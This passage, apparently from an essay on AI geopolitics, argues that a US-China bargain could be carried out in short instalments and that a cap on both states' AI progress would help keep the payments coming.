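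Carrying out the bargain in short instalments would limit how much either side could lose by trusting the other. The United States and China already manage their trade dispute this way, with matching, time-limited suspensions of export restrictions. But short instalments require frequent renewals, and each one gives both governments an opportunity to reopen the terms.

Instalments work only if power shifts slowly enough for each payment to make up for the shift that occurs before the next payment. In the example with gains of 1 a year, the limit was a fall of about 4 percentage points in one year. A cap on both states' AI progress, like the one in *AI 2040*, might therefore do more to keep the payments coming than a larger deposit or a more solemn promise.
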